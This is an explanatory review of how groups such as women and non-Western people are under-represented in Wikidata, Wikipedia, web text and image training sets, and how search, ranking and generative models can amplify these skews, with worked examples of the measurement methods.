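# Under-representation in training data and knowledge bases, and the amplification of stereotypes in search, ranking, recommendation and generated answers

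## What do under-representation and amplification mean, and how are they measured?

A group is under-represented when it makes up a smaller share of a body of data, or of a system's output, than of a stated population. If women are 30% of the people in an occupation but 20% of the people in an archive of photographs of it, the archive under-represents them. Amplification means that a skew grows from one stage to the next, as when a search of that archive returns results in which only 10% of the people are women. Both terms describe a comparison, so neither has a definite meaning unless the baseline is stated.

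Search engines, recommender systems and chatbots all select a few people or items from many. Most research on the makeup of these selections is about women and men in the United States and Europe. Less research covers race, and even less covers age, geography and combined groups such as Black women.

### From a query to a list of names

When someone types "famous physicist" into a search box, the system first finds candidates, a step called retrieval. Older systems match words using an index that lists the documents containing each term. Many newer systems turn the query and each document into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts or images lie close together, and fetch the documents nearest the query. A page about Marie Curie can then come up even if it doesn't contain the phrase "famous physicist". The system then ranks the candidates by their similarity to the query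 and by other signals. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) explains one such signal, Google's PageRank algorithm, which scores a page by the number and quality of the links that point to it.

A recommender system doesn't need a specific query. It usually works from past behaviour, so a person who has watched two films about Einstein gets a third. A language model can answer a question using only the statistical patterns it learned from its training data, the text it was trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Those documents may come from the open web or from a knowledge base, an organised store such as Wikidata (a database of facts that volunteers edit) or a set of Wikipedia articles.

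Training data, image collections and knowledge bases are all records of the world, so we call any of them "the record". The selection stage is when a system picks and orders the few items to show.

### Three shares, and the choice of baseline

A group's share can be measured in the world, in the record and in the output. Measuring its share in the world requires a reference population, which for "famous physicist" could be everyone who works in physics today, everyone who ever published in it, or everyone with a major prize. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) defines a dataset's representativeness bias as divergence from a "known or assumed reference population", and in practice the population is often assumed.

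Go back to the occupation in which women are 30% of workers, 20% of the record and 10% of the results. Measured against the record, the system has halved their share. Measured against the workforce, the record and the system together have cut it to a third. Now change the last number and let the results show 25% women. Against the record, the system has reduced the skew. Against the workforce, women are still under-represented. One auditor reports an improvement, another reports a deficit, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. (Which mix a system ought to show is a further question, and a moral one.)

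In machine learning the usual baseline for amplification is the training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues. For two groups, a simple version of their measure takes the distance of the output share from 50% and subtracts the distance of the record share from 50%:

amplification = |output share − 50| − |record share − 50|

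In the example this gives 40 − 30, or 10 percentage points. A negative value means the model reduces the skew in its data. Zero means it copies the skew, so a model with no amplification can still show hardly any women. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 measure combines different types of amplification and does not account for groups that differ in size to begin with. Their replacement separates the effect of a person's group on the predicted label from the effect of the label on the predicted group.

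Even when training data is the agreed baseline, measured amplification depends on which part of that data is counted. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection of captioned images it was trained on. Women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated images of engineers. The prompts in the experiment left gender out, whereas people who write captions tend to mention it when it is unexpected. Captions stated gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics. When the comparison was limited to engineer captions that also left gender out, women made up 10% of the training images, the same as in the output.

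Dropping captions with gender words reduced average amplification across occupations from 12.57 points to 8.66. Also limiting the captions to those whose embeddings lay closest to the prompts reduced it to 4.35. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from a mismatch between the prompts and the captions, but some remained after the correction. The correction doesn't change what a user sees. A prompt for an engineer still produces a woman in one image out of ten, and the original comparison with the training data is irrelevant to anyone concerned with the workforce.

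### Shift and exaggeration

A single occupation cannot reveal the pattern behind a skew. Perhaps the system shows fewer women everywhere. Or perhaps it enlarges whatever majority exists, so that engineers come out more male and nurses more female than they are. The name for a change that runs the same way across all occupations is shift, and the name for the enlargement of existing majorities is exaggeration. A regression across many occupations separates them:

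logit(output share) = α + β · logit(world share)

The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Odds are useful here because they reflect that a fall from 20% to 10% is a bigger change than a fall from 30% to 20%, although both are ten points. The first cuts the odds by more than half, the second by about two fifths. The logit also keeps every predicted share between 0 and 100%. If α = 0 and β = 1, the share in the output matches the share in the world.

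When α = 0 and β = 2, the effect is pure exaggeration. Doubling the logit squares the odds, so a world share of 30%, with odds of 3/7 (about 0.43), becomes an output share of about 15.5%, with odds of about 0.18. Similarly, 70% becomes about 84.5%, while 50% stays the same. An auditor who averaged the 30% and 70% occupations would find 50% women in both the world and the output, and would report no problem.

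Setting α = −0.5 and β = 1 multiplies the odds by about 0.61 in every occupation. The 30% share falls to about 21%, the 50% share to about 38% and the 70% share to about 59%. This is a pure shift, which an average across occupations would show. When β is below 1, the system shrinks the differences between occupations and makes them look more balanced than they are.

The equation needs care for groups that are a minority nearly everywhere. With α = 0 and β = 2, a group with a 10% share drops to about 1.2%. If its share lies below half in every occupation, exaggeration lowers it in all of them, and on a chart this looks just like a shift. One repair is to measure the shift at the group's own typical share instead of at 50%. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, an audit of invented workers described by language models, do this by centring the regression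 at each group's median share of an occupation. (They use the plain share as predictor where the equation above has its logit, so their raw slopes cannot be read against a value of 1.)

### Diversity and parity

Regression requires data on many occupations. For a single list of names, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), which tests how language models recommend physicists, uses two scores that run from 0 to 1. Here, p is each group's share of the list, q is its share of the reference population and k is the number of groups.

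- Diversity = −Σ p·log(p) / log(k). This is normalised entropy. It reaches 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group fills the list.
- Parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|. The subtracted part is the total variation distance, the share of the list that would have to change groups to match the reference. A parity of 1 is an exact match.

Take a reference population of authors that is 10% women, an invented figure, and score four possible lists of 100 names:

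| Women on the list | Men on the list | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The balanced list has the best diversity score and the worst parity score. The list with no women scores much better on parity, and ties with a list that has twice as many women as the reference. Parity measures how far a list departs from the reference, but not in which direction, and leaving out a small group entirely worsens the score only slightly. Diversity doesn't show which group is larger, so 90 women and 10 men would score the same 0.47 as 10 women and 90 men. Readers therefore need the raw shares to interpret either score.

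Espín-Noboa and Méndez take their reference shares from authors published in the journals of the American Physical Society. A perfect parity score therefore means that the measured shares match that publication record. It does not measure any under-representation already in the record.

Both formulas also treat every position on a list equally, though people look at the top more than the bottom. Researchers use "exposure" to mean the attention an item can expect from its position. A list with one woman in first place has the same diversity and parity as a list with one woman in tenth place, but it gives women much more exposure.

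Measurements from short lists are noisy. If a system drew ten names at random from a record with 20% women, it would return one woman or none about 38% of the time. A single page of ten results with one woman is therefore weak evidence of amplification, and a serious audit needs many queries. Measured bias also varies between training runs, so Wang and Russakovsky recommend confidence intervals.

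### Where the group labels come from

All these formulas require knowing which group each person belongs to, and usually nobody has asked them. Surveys in which people identify themselves give the best evidence, but they are impractical for millions of authors or photographs, and administrative files are hard to share and link. So researchers infer group membership, most often from names.

A typical tool for inferring gender from names looks each name up in a reference list, such as the baby names in US Social Security records. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, a tool that labels every Leslie a woman is wrong about the other 23%. Lockhart and colleagues tested such tools against the self-reported identities of 19,924 social scientists.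 The most popular tool, genderize.io, got gender wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 13% of Chinese men and 43% of Chinese women.

More data would not fix this, because some of the information is lost when a name is written in the Latin alphabet. For example, 张伟 (masculine) and 张薇 (feminine) both become "Zhang Wei". The errors for race were larger. The best tool mislabelled fewer than 10% of White scholars, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars.

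Errors in inferring gender from names can make the differences between occupations look smaller than they are. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on 11,999 marathon finishers whose gender the race organisers had on file. One of them, Gender API, labelled 12.1% of the women as men and 4.7% of the men as women when it had no information on nationality. If the same rates held elsewhere, a list with 10% women would appear to have 13%, a list with 30% would appear to have about 30%, and a list with 70% would appear to have about 63%. A system that reproduced the 30% and 70% shares perfectly would then seem to soften stereotypes, with a β of about 0.82, and a system that exaggerated stereotypes would seem to do so less than it does.

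The rates vary by region, though. Gender API failed on 18.6% of names from Asia and 2.4% of names from Europe, and in Asia it misclassified women as men more often than the reverse. A list with more Asian names would therefore look more male even if the share of women were the same.

Keeping only high-confidence labels reduces errors but leaves more people unlabelled. In the marathon data, a 90% confidence threshold cut the error rate of another tool, NamSor, from 4.8% to 1.1% of the names it labelled. When names without a label are counted as errors, the threshold raised the rate from 4.8% to 21.7%. The unlabelled people are not a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the results.

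Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found the same trade-off in language models, using North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only about half of them, and its "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters. An older tool, restricted to the half of voters it was most confident about, was right about 94.1%. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) explains that thresholds can also bias the count, because some groups' typical names are more distinctive than others' and pass the threshold more easily. In the United States, this overestimates the share of White authors.

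*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) reports that surnames identify Asian and Hispanic women less accurately than Asian and Hispanic men, partly because some women take a husband's name. Lockhart and colleagues found no overall difference between women and men in racial misclassification, though name changes contributed more to women's errors. An audit of a combined group, such as Hispanic women, can therefore be less accurate than the tool's average accuracy suggests.

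Audits of pictures label gender from faces. Seshadri and colleagues used an image classifier and kept only the faces whose gender it predicted with at least 90% probability. Lockhart and colleagues cite earlier work in which face classifiers were least accurate for women with dark skin. Urchs and colleagues had a student assign gender to German professors by hand, from names and profile pictures. In running text, auditors can count pronouns and gendered words, which show how a writer referred to someone but may not match how that person identifies.

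How much of this counts as error depends on the question. If a study asks what viewers take away from pictures of physicists, the gender they perceive from faces and names is the right thing to measure. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) allows human annotators to guess gender for that purpose. It is much stricter when a study makes claims about who the people are. It says that nobody can bound the error of name-based labels in a new setting without asking the people themselves. Comparisons of a record with a workforce make claims of this kind, and few of them meet the stricter standard.

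Some measurements leave people out altogether. A tool that assigns only two genders mislabels every non-binary person, as happened in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, where the tool also misgendered 57% of transgender scholars. Even with better labels, the baseline may be missing. The US employment tables that van der Linden and colleagues used have no figures for non-binary workers or for combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, so the audit could not test how fairly the models portrayed these groups.

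### Representational harm

Researchers who object to skewed search results, such as those for "famous physicist", usually appeal to representational harm, a term they trace to work by Barocas and colleagues and by Crawford in 2017. This kind of harm affects what people believe about a group and the group's standing in society. The standard example is an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) distinguishes representational harm from allocational harm, the unfair denial of opportunities or resources. A skewed result for "famous physicist" doesn't deny anyone a job or loan, but a skewed ranking of job candidates can cause both kinds of harm because a place near the top is itself the opportunity.

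Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that the literature uses "harm" both for what a system does and for the effects in the world. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as system behaviours, and reserve "harm" for the effect of further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy. In their view, entrenchment happens as soon as an output reproduces the hierarchy, while changes in belief or feeling may come then or later. An experiment can test for a change in belief, but it is much less clear what observation would show that an output had entrenched a hierarchy when nobody's beliefs had changed, so that part of the definition rests on theory.

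A group's absence can also be a harm. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) distinguish failing to show a group at all from portraying it with the features of a dominant group. They also argue that accuracy is not enough to judge a portrayal. Groups change and disagree about themselves, so there is often no fixed original to compare a portrayal with, and a faithful portrayal can still help keep an unjust order in place. They instead ask whether a depiction diminishes people's ability to take part in society as equals. By that test, a list of physicists that exactly matched a mostly male record, with a parity of 1, could still do harm.

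## Who is missing from the records that AI systems draw on, and why?

A record of physicists can end up mostly male in three ways. Universities may have kept women out of physics (exclusion). Women may have worked as physicists without anyone writing about them (neglect). Or the sources may exist, but the people who compile today's databases and encyclopaedias left the women out (omission). These causes act one after another and need different repairs. An editor can fix an omission in an afternoon, but fixing neglect takes a historian or a journalist. Adding to the record can't repair exclusion, because women whom no university would train didn't get the chance to make the discoveries it would list.

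### Exclusion, neglect and omission

Exclusion is easiest to see where a rule enforces it. The Catholic Church ordains only men, and Kronk (2026) reported in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* that women make up 0.00% of the Catholic priests in Wikidata. Wikidata's editors did not cause that figure. Informal exclusion is harder to spot, but Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser (2018) estimated in *The gender gap in science* that scientific journals invite men to submit papers at about twice the rate at which they invite women.

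The best evidence of neglect comes from *Biographical articles in scientific literature*, which covers 190,350 biographical articles that scholars wrote about each other in journals from 1945 to 2014. At the start, over 90% were about men. Women's share rose until about the 1970s and then stayed at around 20%. It was lower in the sciences, at 14% in the life sciences and just over 12% in the physical sciences. Some of this gap reflects earlier exclusion, because journals often write about people when they retire or die. But that delay doesn't easily explain why women's share stayed flat for forty years while more women were entering science.

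Omission is the hardest cause to prove. Chemistry World's *Female scientists' pages keep disappearing from Wikipedia* describes a dispute over whether to delete the biography of a Black woman chemist. It finds no simple explanation, and points to societal pressures, the makeup of Wikipedia's editors and the encyclopaedia's bureaucracy. Editors who vote to delete a biography usually argue that the person has had too little independent coverage. The cause is neglect if they are right and omission if they are wrong, and outsiders can rarely tell which without checking the sources themselves.

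### What the 2026 audit of Wikidata counted

On 6 August 2026, Kronk downloaded Wikidata's 6,505,428 entries on people. About 80% had a stated gender. Of these, 28.71% were women, 71.27% were men, and 0.02% had a non-binary or trans label. Wikidata labels trans women separately, so the figure for women excludes them. Women made up 11.2% of physicists, 14.8% of computer scientists and 81.4% of nurses.

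Kronk compares the overall figure with 50%. Exclusion, neglect and omission all add to the gap between the two, and the total does not show how much each one contributes. For example, a database that covered every general, bishop and physicist in history would still contain mostly men.

Only 38% of the people had a stated citizenship. About 53% of the citizenship statements named a country in Western Europe or North America, which have 14% of the world's population. That is about 3.8 times their population share, though people with several citizenships count more than once and many of the people in Wikidata died long ago. Kronk also reports that women from outside these regions appear at 0.11 times their expected share, and such figures for combined groups are rare. The direction is believable, but the exact figure is uncertain because some of the audit's ratios don't match its own percentages.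 For Western citizenship, the audit gives a ratio of 5.50 instead of 3.8.

The birthplace finding looks the most extreme. Kronk matched birthplaces to a map of settlement density and classed only 2.48% as rural, compared with 27.4% of the world's population. However, the match worked for just 28% of people. Another 64% had no birthplace on file, and the remaining 8% had one that Kronk could not classify, often because it lacked coordinates. Small villages seem more likely than cities to lack coordinates, and Kronk recommends that editors add them. If all the unclassified birthplaces were villages, the rural share of known birthplaces would be about 24%, still slightly below 27.4%. The map also shows settlements at a single date, so a person born in a village that later became part of a city counts as urban.

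### A missing label is not a missing person

A search of Wikidata cannot return someone who has no entry there. If a person's entry lacks a gender or ethnicity, a search by name or occupation will still find them. They are left out only when a search filters on the missing attribute or an auditor counts people by it.

With enough labels, an auditor can at least put limits on the true share. The lower limit assumes that none of the unlabelled people belong to the group, and the upper limit assumes that all of them do. Applied to Kronk's counts, this gives:

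| Group | Share among labelled people | Lowest possible share of everyone | Highest possible share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28.7% | 23.0% | 42.8% |
| Born in a rural place | 2.5% | 0.7% | 72.4% |
| African Americans | 22.4% | 0.3% | 99.1% |
| People who are not heterosexual | 75.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Women therefore make up less than half of the people in the download, whatever the missing gender labels would be. The ethnicity figures don't support a similar conclusion, because just under 1.2% of people had an ethnicity statement. African Americans are the largest labelled group, but this mostly reflects whose ethnicity editors record. Sexual orientation is the most extreme case, with a statement for only 0.23% of people. Three quarters of those people were not heterosexual, because editors seldom record that someone is straight.

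Statisticians call data "missing at random" when other recorded facts explain the gaps, for example when obscure people have fewer details on file. They call data "missing not at random" when the gaps depend on the missing value itself, which is a worse problem. Kronk's tests suggested that gender, citizenship and birthplace are missing at random, while ethnicity and sexual orientation are missing not at random. No test can settle this, because it would require the missing values. Editors should not fill every gap, because a database that listed the sexual orientation of millions of people would seriously invade their privacy.

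People can also be missing only for readers of certain languages. Every person in the download had a name recorded in English, but only 18.2% had one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili.

### Race among scientists and engineers

The difference between labels and people matters for some often-repeated figures. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, reports that white people make up 37% of the people in the database, but 84% of the scientists and 71% of the engineers.

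All three figures come from *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter, 2021), which counted only people whose Wikidata entry includes an ethnicity. The study sorted the 50 most common ethnicities into races by hand and compared the result with today's world population. So 84% is the white share of scientists with a recorded ethnicity, and the white share of all scientists in Wikidata is unknown.

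In the study's tables, 1.1% of the scientists were Asian by race, but about 7% came from Asia by citizenship. The most likely reason is that editors rarely state the ethnicity of a Japanese or Indian scientist. The tables list Africa's share of citizenships as 0.00%, because the study counted only the 50 most common countries and apparently no African country was among them. Shaik and colleagues write that Wikidata under-represents every race except white people, yet in their overall figures Black people (18.6% against 14.8%) and Asian people (39.4% against 31.1%) both exceed their share of the world population.

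The citizenship figures for Europe are more reliable. Shaik and colleagues found that 57% of people whose citizenship was counted were European, compared with 9% of the world population, and Kronk's newer count also shows that Europeans are over-represented. Nobody has a reliable figure for race across Wikidata as a whole.

### Does Wikipedia distort more than Wikidata?

Ripoll and colleagues report that Wikidata reflects the gender diversity of the real world, whereas Wikipedia amplifies its biases. This claim rests on a single 2024 study, by Centelles and Ferran-Ferrer, of how the two projects organise their categories. The study is evidence about how they classify people and topics, but much weaker evidence about how many women each includes.

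Women are 20.4% of the biographies on English Wikipedia and at least 23% of the people in Kronk's Wikidata download. One plausible reason for the higher share in Wikidata is that it has looser entry requirements and accepts many people who have no Wikipedia article.

The review also concludes that Wikidata's gender gap seems to reflect society and the sources editors use, but it attributes the gap between Western and non-Western art to the project itself. Western artists have about four times as many statements as non-Western ones, and Western artworks nine times as many, which the review considers out of proportion to their number or notability. This inference is uncertain because editors can only enter facts they can find, and museums and publishers may have documented Western art more thoroughly. If so, the gap would come from those institutions' neglect of non-Western art.

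### Wikipedia's biographies and its notability rule

Wikipedia generally accepts a biography only if its subject is "notable", which usually means that reliable publications independent of the person have covered them in some depth. This rule keeps out advertising and vanity pages, but it also reproduces gaps in earlier coverage. If newspapers and journals wrote less about women, even an unbiased editor will write fewer biographies of them.

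In July 2015, volunteers founded Women in Red to write Wikipedia's missing biographies of women. The project is named after the red links that mark articles nobody has written yet. When it began, women were the subjects of 15.5% of biographies on English Wikipedia, according to Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone*. Their share passed 20% in December 2024. By 20 June 2026, it was 20.38% of 2,135,812 biographies, according to the project's published count.

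This progress is slow in large part because new biographies are few compared with the two million already in the encyclopaedia. Between December 2024 and March 2026 it gained 79,293 biographies, of which 22,539, or 28%, were about women. That is a higher share than among older articles, but if women's share of new biographies stayed at 28%, their share of the total could never rise above 28%.

In at least one group of living scientists, women have become more likely than men to have a biography. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at 146 US research universities and checked who had one. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports that women were significantly less likely than men to have a biography until 2018. The gap reversed in 2022. By 2024, 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a biography, according to WIA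 Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026).

Editors affiliated with the Women in Red project created 78 of the 163 biographies of these women that date from 2015 or later. Students whose courses encourage them to write for Wikipedia created some of the others.

Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany by Spagert, İnal and Wolf. There too, women in science and engineering were more likely than their male colleagues to have a biography on German Wikipedia, while other fields showed no difference. These groups are too narrow to tell us much about artists, politicians or women who died a century ago. But the results do show that most biographies can be of men even when, among the people editors are choosing from now, women are more likely to have one. Exclusion still affects the total. In the US census, women were 47% of assistant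 professors of biology but only 30% of full professors.

### The dispute over deletions

Any editor can nominate a Wikipedia article for deletion, and volunteers then debate whether its subject is notable. According to Furl's summary of *Ms. Categorized*, Francesca Tripodi observed editing events, interviewed editors and analysed more than 20,000 biographies that editors had nominated. She found that biographies of women who meet Wikipedia's criteria are more often judged non-notable and nominated than those of men, according to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Francesca Tripodi spotlights gender inequality on Wikipedia*. This is the most direct evidence of omission, because these women had already got past exclusion and neglect.

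Bayer and Czarking0 offer a general caution that a gap in coverage need not come from editors' bias. The caution has some force for deletions, because women's biographies are newer on average and editors may well scrutinise new articles more. Women are the subjects of 28% of recently added biographies and 20% of all existing ones, so nominators who picked new articles without regard to gender would still choose women's biographies more often than their 20% share would predict.

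The biology census also found that, among professors with a biography, the women had shorter careers, fewer publications and citations, and a lower h-index than the men (an h-index of 20 means that 20 of a researcher's papers have at least 20 citations each). Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar conclude that men now need more research output to get a biography. If so, even-handed editors would question a larger share of the women's articles than of the men's. But the census covers one discipline in 2024, after years of campaigning. In the mid-2010s, researchers reported that the women on Wikipedia were slightly more notable on average than the men.

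Neither reply refutes Tripodi's finding, because it is about women who do meet the criteria. A convincing test would compare nomination rates for men's and women's biographies of the same age, with equally good sources. Until someone runs that test, bias in nominations is likely but its size is uncertain.

Even women who have articles are not on an equal footing with men. In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015) found that many language editions covered women well but portrayed them very differently from men. Langrock and González-Bailón later found that a reader who follows links from a random article is much less likely to reach a woman artist than a man, according to a summary of their work by the Annenberg School for Communication, *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. They urge editors to add links to new biographies and to improve the infoboxes,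 the panels of basic facts beside an article. Fewer incoming links can also lower a page's PageRank score.

### Text for training language models

Training collections have no notability rule. Companies and researchers gather most of the text from the web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read, so auditors analyze it by counting words.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. For most occupations, the female share was lower than women's share of the US workforce.

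The scores for construction and computing leaned heavily male, while those for healthcare support, where women hold most of the jobs in the United States, were almost exactly even. The text therefore seems to under-represent women even in work where they are the majority. The method may account for part of this, because a "he" in a sentence about a nurse can refer to the patient, and such pronouns pull the score for every occupation towards the overall mix of pronouns.

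Developers first train a model on a huge collection like Dolma, then on example requests and replies that teach it to follow instructions. This later data can look quite different. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) counted gendered words in 2.1 million such examples for OLMo 3, an open model, and found 7.7% more female words than male ones. Yet for most of the 15 occupations they examined, most mentions were of men. Their choice of occupations explains some of this, because in real life men dominate two of the three types they selected. Still, a collection can mention women more often than men overall and seldom show them at work. Researchers have tested whether such counts affect what models write, with mixed results.

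### Captioned images for training image models

In the newest count of faces, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from LAION-5B, a version of the LAION collection with billions of images. They ran two face-analysis tools on the 79,902 usable faces. FairFace classed 57–61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classed more than 70% as male. Both tools classed 50–60% as White, and people aged 20 to 39 dominated in both sets of results.

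For a sample this large, chance accounts for about half a percentage point of error. The two tools' results differ by roughly ten points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelling. Fewer than half of the sampled addresses still led to an image, and nobody knows whether the missing images showed the same mix of people.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people across the whole of an older, smaller collection instead of a sample. They covered nearly 200 million people, using whole bodies as well as faces. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% were labelled White, four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear race label. Among those who did, over 56% were White, in line with the count for LAION-5B. The labels are rough, though.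 When two people labelled the same pictures by race, they agreed with each other barely more than with the software.

On either count, women are far less scarce in these images than in Wikipedia, probably because people don't have to be notable to appear in a photograph on the web. Older women are scarce, though, which an overall share would not show. In LAION-5B, FairFace found more women than expected below the age of 30 and more men than expected above it, and DeepFace found the same pattern with the dividing line at 40. Evidence on other combined groups is weaker. Middle Eastern women were under-represented in both tools' results, but the results conflicted on whether Black women were over- or under-represented.

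Captions can associate some groups with crime, which a count of the people in the images would not show. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole collection. The share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high in the matching images, and the share of Black people was one and a half times as high. The share of White people was 22% lower. A model trained on this collection therefore learns from few images of Middle Eastern people, and those images are unusually likely to have captions with words about crime.

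### Benchmarks built from Wikipedia

Developers judge language models partly by benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. If the questions are mostly about men, a model can score well while answering questions about women poorly, and its developers have less reason to fix that.

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviews the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and analyses the data of 20. It uses Wikidata to look up the gender of the people in the questions, and finds a prominent gender gap in every benchmark built from Wikipedia. One of these, DROP, draws on articles about American football, so its gap began with the choice of topic.

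The imbalance also comes from sources other than Wikipedia. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge and doesn't require famous people, but its question writers defaulted to men: 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and only 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

Geography and religion are skewed as well. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the location was the United States in 56% of the questions where one could be identified. Christianity or Catholicism ranked among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data to check.

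Kraft and colleagues suspected that the makeup of the question writers and annotators caused these gaps, but could not test this. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 came with no demographic information about them, and none included the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity.

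## How can a skewed record produce an even more skewed result?

A system that showed each group in proportion to its share of the record would preserve the record's gaps, but many systems widen them. Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates has 700 from group A and 300 from group B. B's share of the results can fall far below 30% because the system keeps only the highest scores, always gives the most likely answer, has learned to associate a role with A, or adds its earlier results to the record.

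### A small gap in scores and a high cut-off

Suppose each candidate has a relevance score. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 0 in A and −0.5 in B. This gap is modest, since a random member of B still outscores a random member of A about 36% of the time. The system shows only candidates who score above a threshold.

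| Threshold | Members of A above it | Members of B above it | B's share of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| 0 | 350 | 93 | 21% |
| 1 | 111 | 20 | 15% |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 10% |

B's share keeps falling because the gap between the groups has a larger effect at higher scores. A member of A is 2.4 times as likely as a member of B to score above 1, and 3.7 times as likely to score above 2. A search engine that picks ten results from millions of pages takes only the highest scores, so even a small gap could have a large effect.

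A cut-off can produce unequal outcomes even when two groups have the same average. If B had the same average as A but a spread 20% smaller, a cut-off of 2 would again leave it with 10% of the results. A cut-off can also favour the smaller group. If B's average were half a standard deviation higher than A's, B would make up 56% of the candidates above 2.

The half standard deviation is an invented figure, and search companies don't publish their scores. But several factors commonly used in scoring differ between groups. Women artists' pages are harder to reach than men's by following Wikipedia's links, which can lower their PageRank scores. The women biology professors with Wikipedia biographies had fewer citations than the men, so a ranking by total citations would put them lower even if their work were equally good. Length may matter too, because Wikidata tends to have longer entries for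 Western artists, and longer entries contain more words that can match a query, although some ranking formulas correct for this.

Past neglect can therefore disadvantage a group twice, by reducing the number of entries about it and by lowering the scores of the entries that exist. Once there is a gap in scores, the effect of the cut-off follows arithmetically, but these examples don't show how large a gap remains after a working search engine combines all its signals.

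### Always giving the most likely answer

Some systems must choose a single answer for each case, such as a label for a photograph. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a hypothetical set of pictures of women in healthcare that contain no clue to whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. If the training data has twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate strategy is to label every woman a nurse, which raises the share of nurses from two thirds in the data to 100% in the labels.

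If the correct answer is "A" in 70% of cases and "B" in 30%, a model that always answers "A" is right 70% of the time. A model that answers at random in the same proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The random model would keep B's share at 30%, but a developer who rewards accuracy alone will prefer the model that never answers "B".

Most real pictures do contain clues, so the effect is usually partial. The classic demonstration is *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model on imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in only 16% of the model's labels for new pictures, so women's share rose from 67% to 84%. (The 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) A model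 that recognised the cook's gender in about half of the pictures and answered "woman" for the rest would produce a rise of this size.

Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points across 66 types of object in a second collection, MS-COCO. For activities and objects where one gender already made up more than 70% of the people, the averages were 7.2 and 8.1 points respectively. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's choices across the whole set of pictures, aiming to keep each gender ratio within five points of the ratio in the training data. On the test pictures, this cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

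### What later work corrected

Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the MS-COCO predictions and found cases where the 2017 measure got the direction of the change in bias wrong. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But the collection has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so women appear with ovens more often than chance would predict. The model strengthened the association between women and ovens, and the measure recorded this as a ten-point reduction in bias.

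Keyboards show a different problem. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% to 83% because the model too often labelled people near a keyboard as men. Its keyboard detection did not cause the rise, since it detected too few keyboards in pictures of men. A developer trying to correct the problem would have needed to work on the gender labelling.

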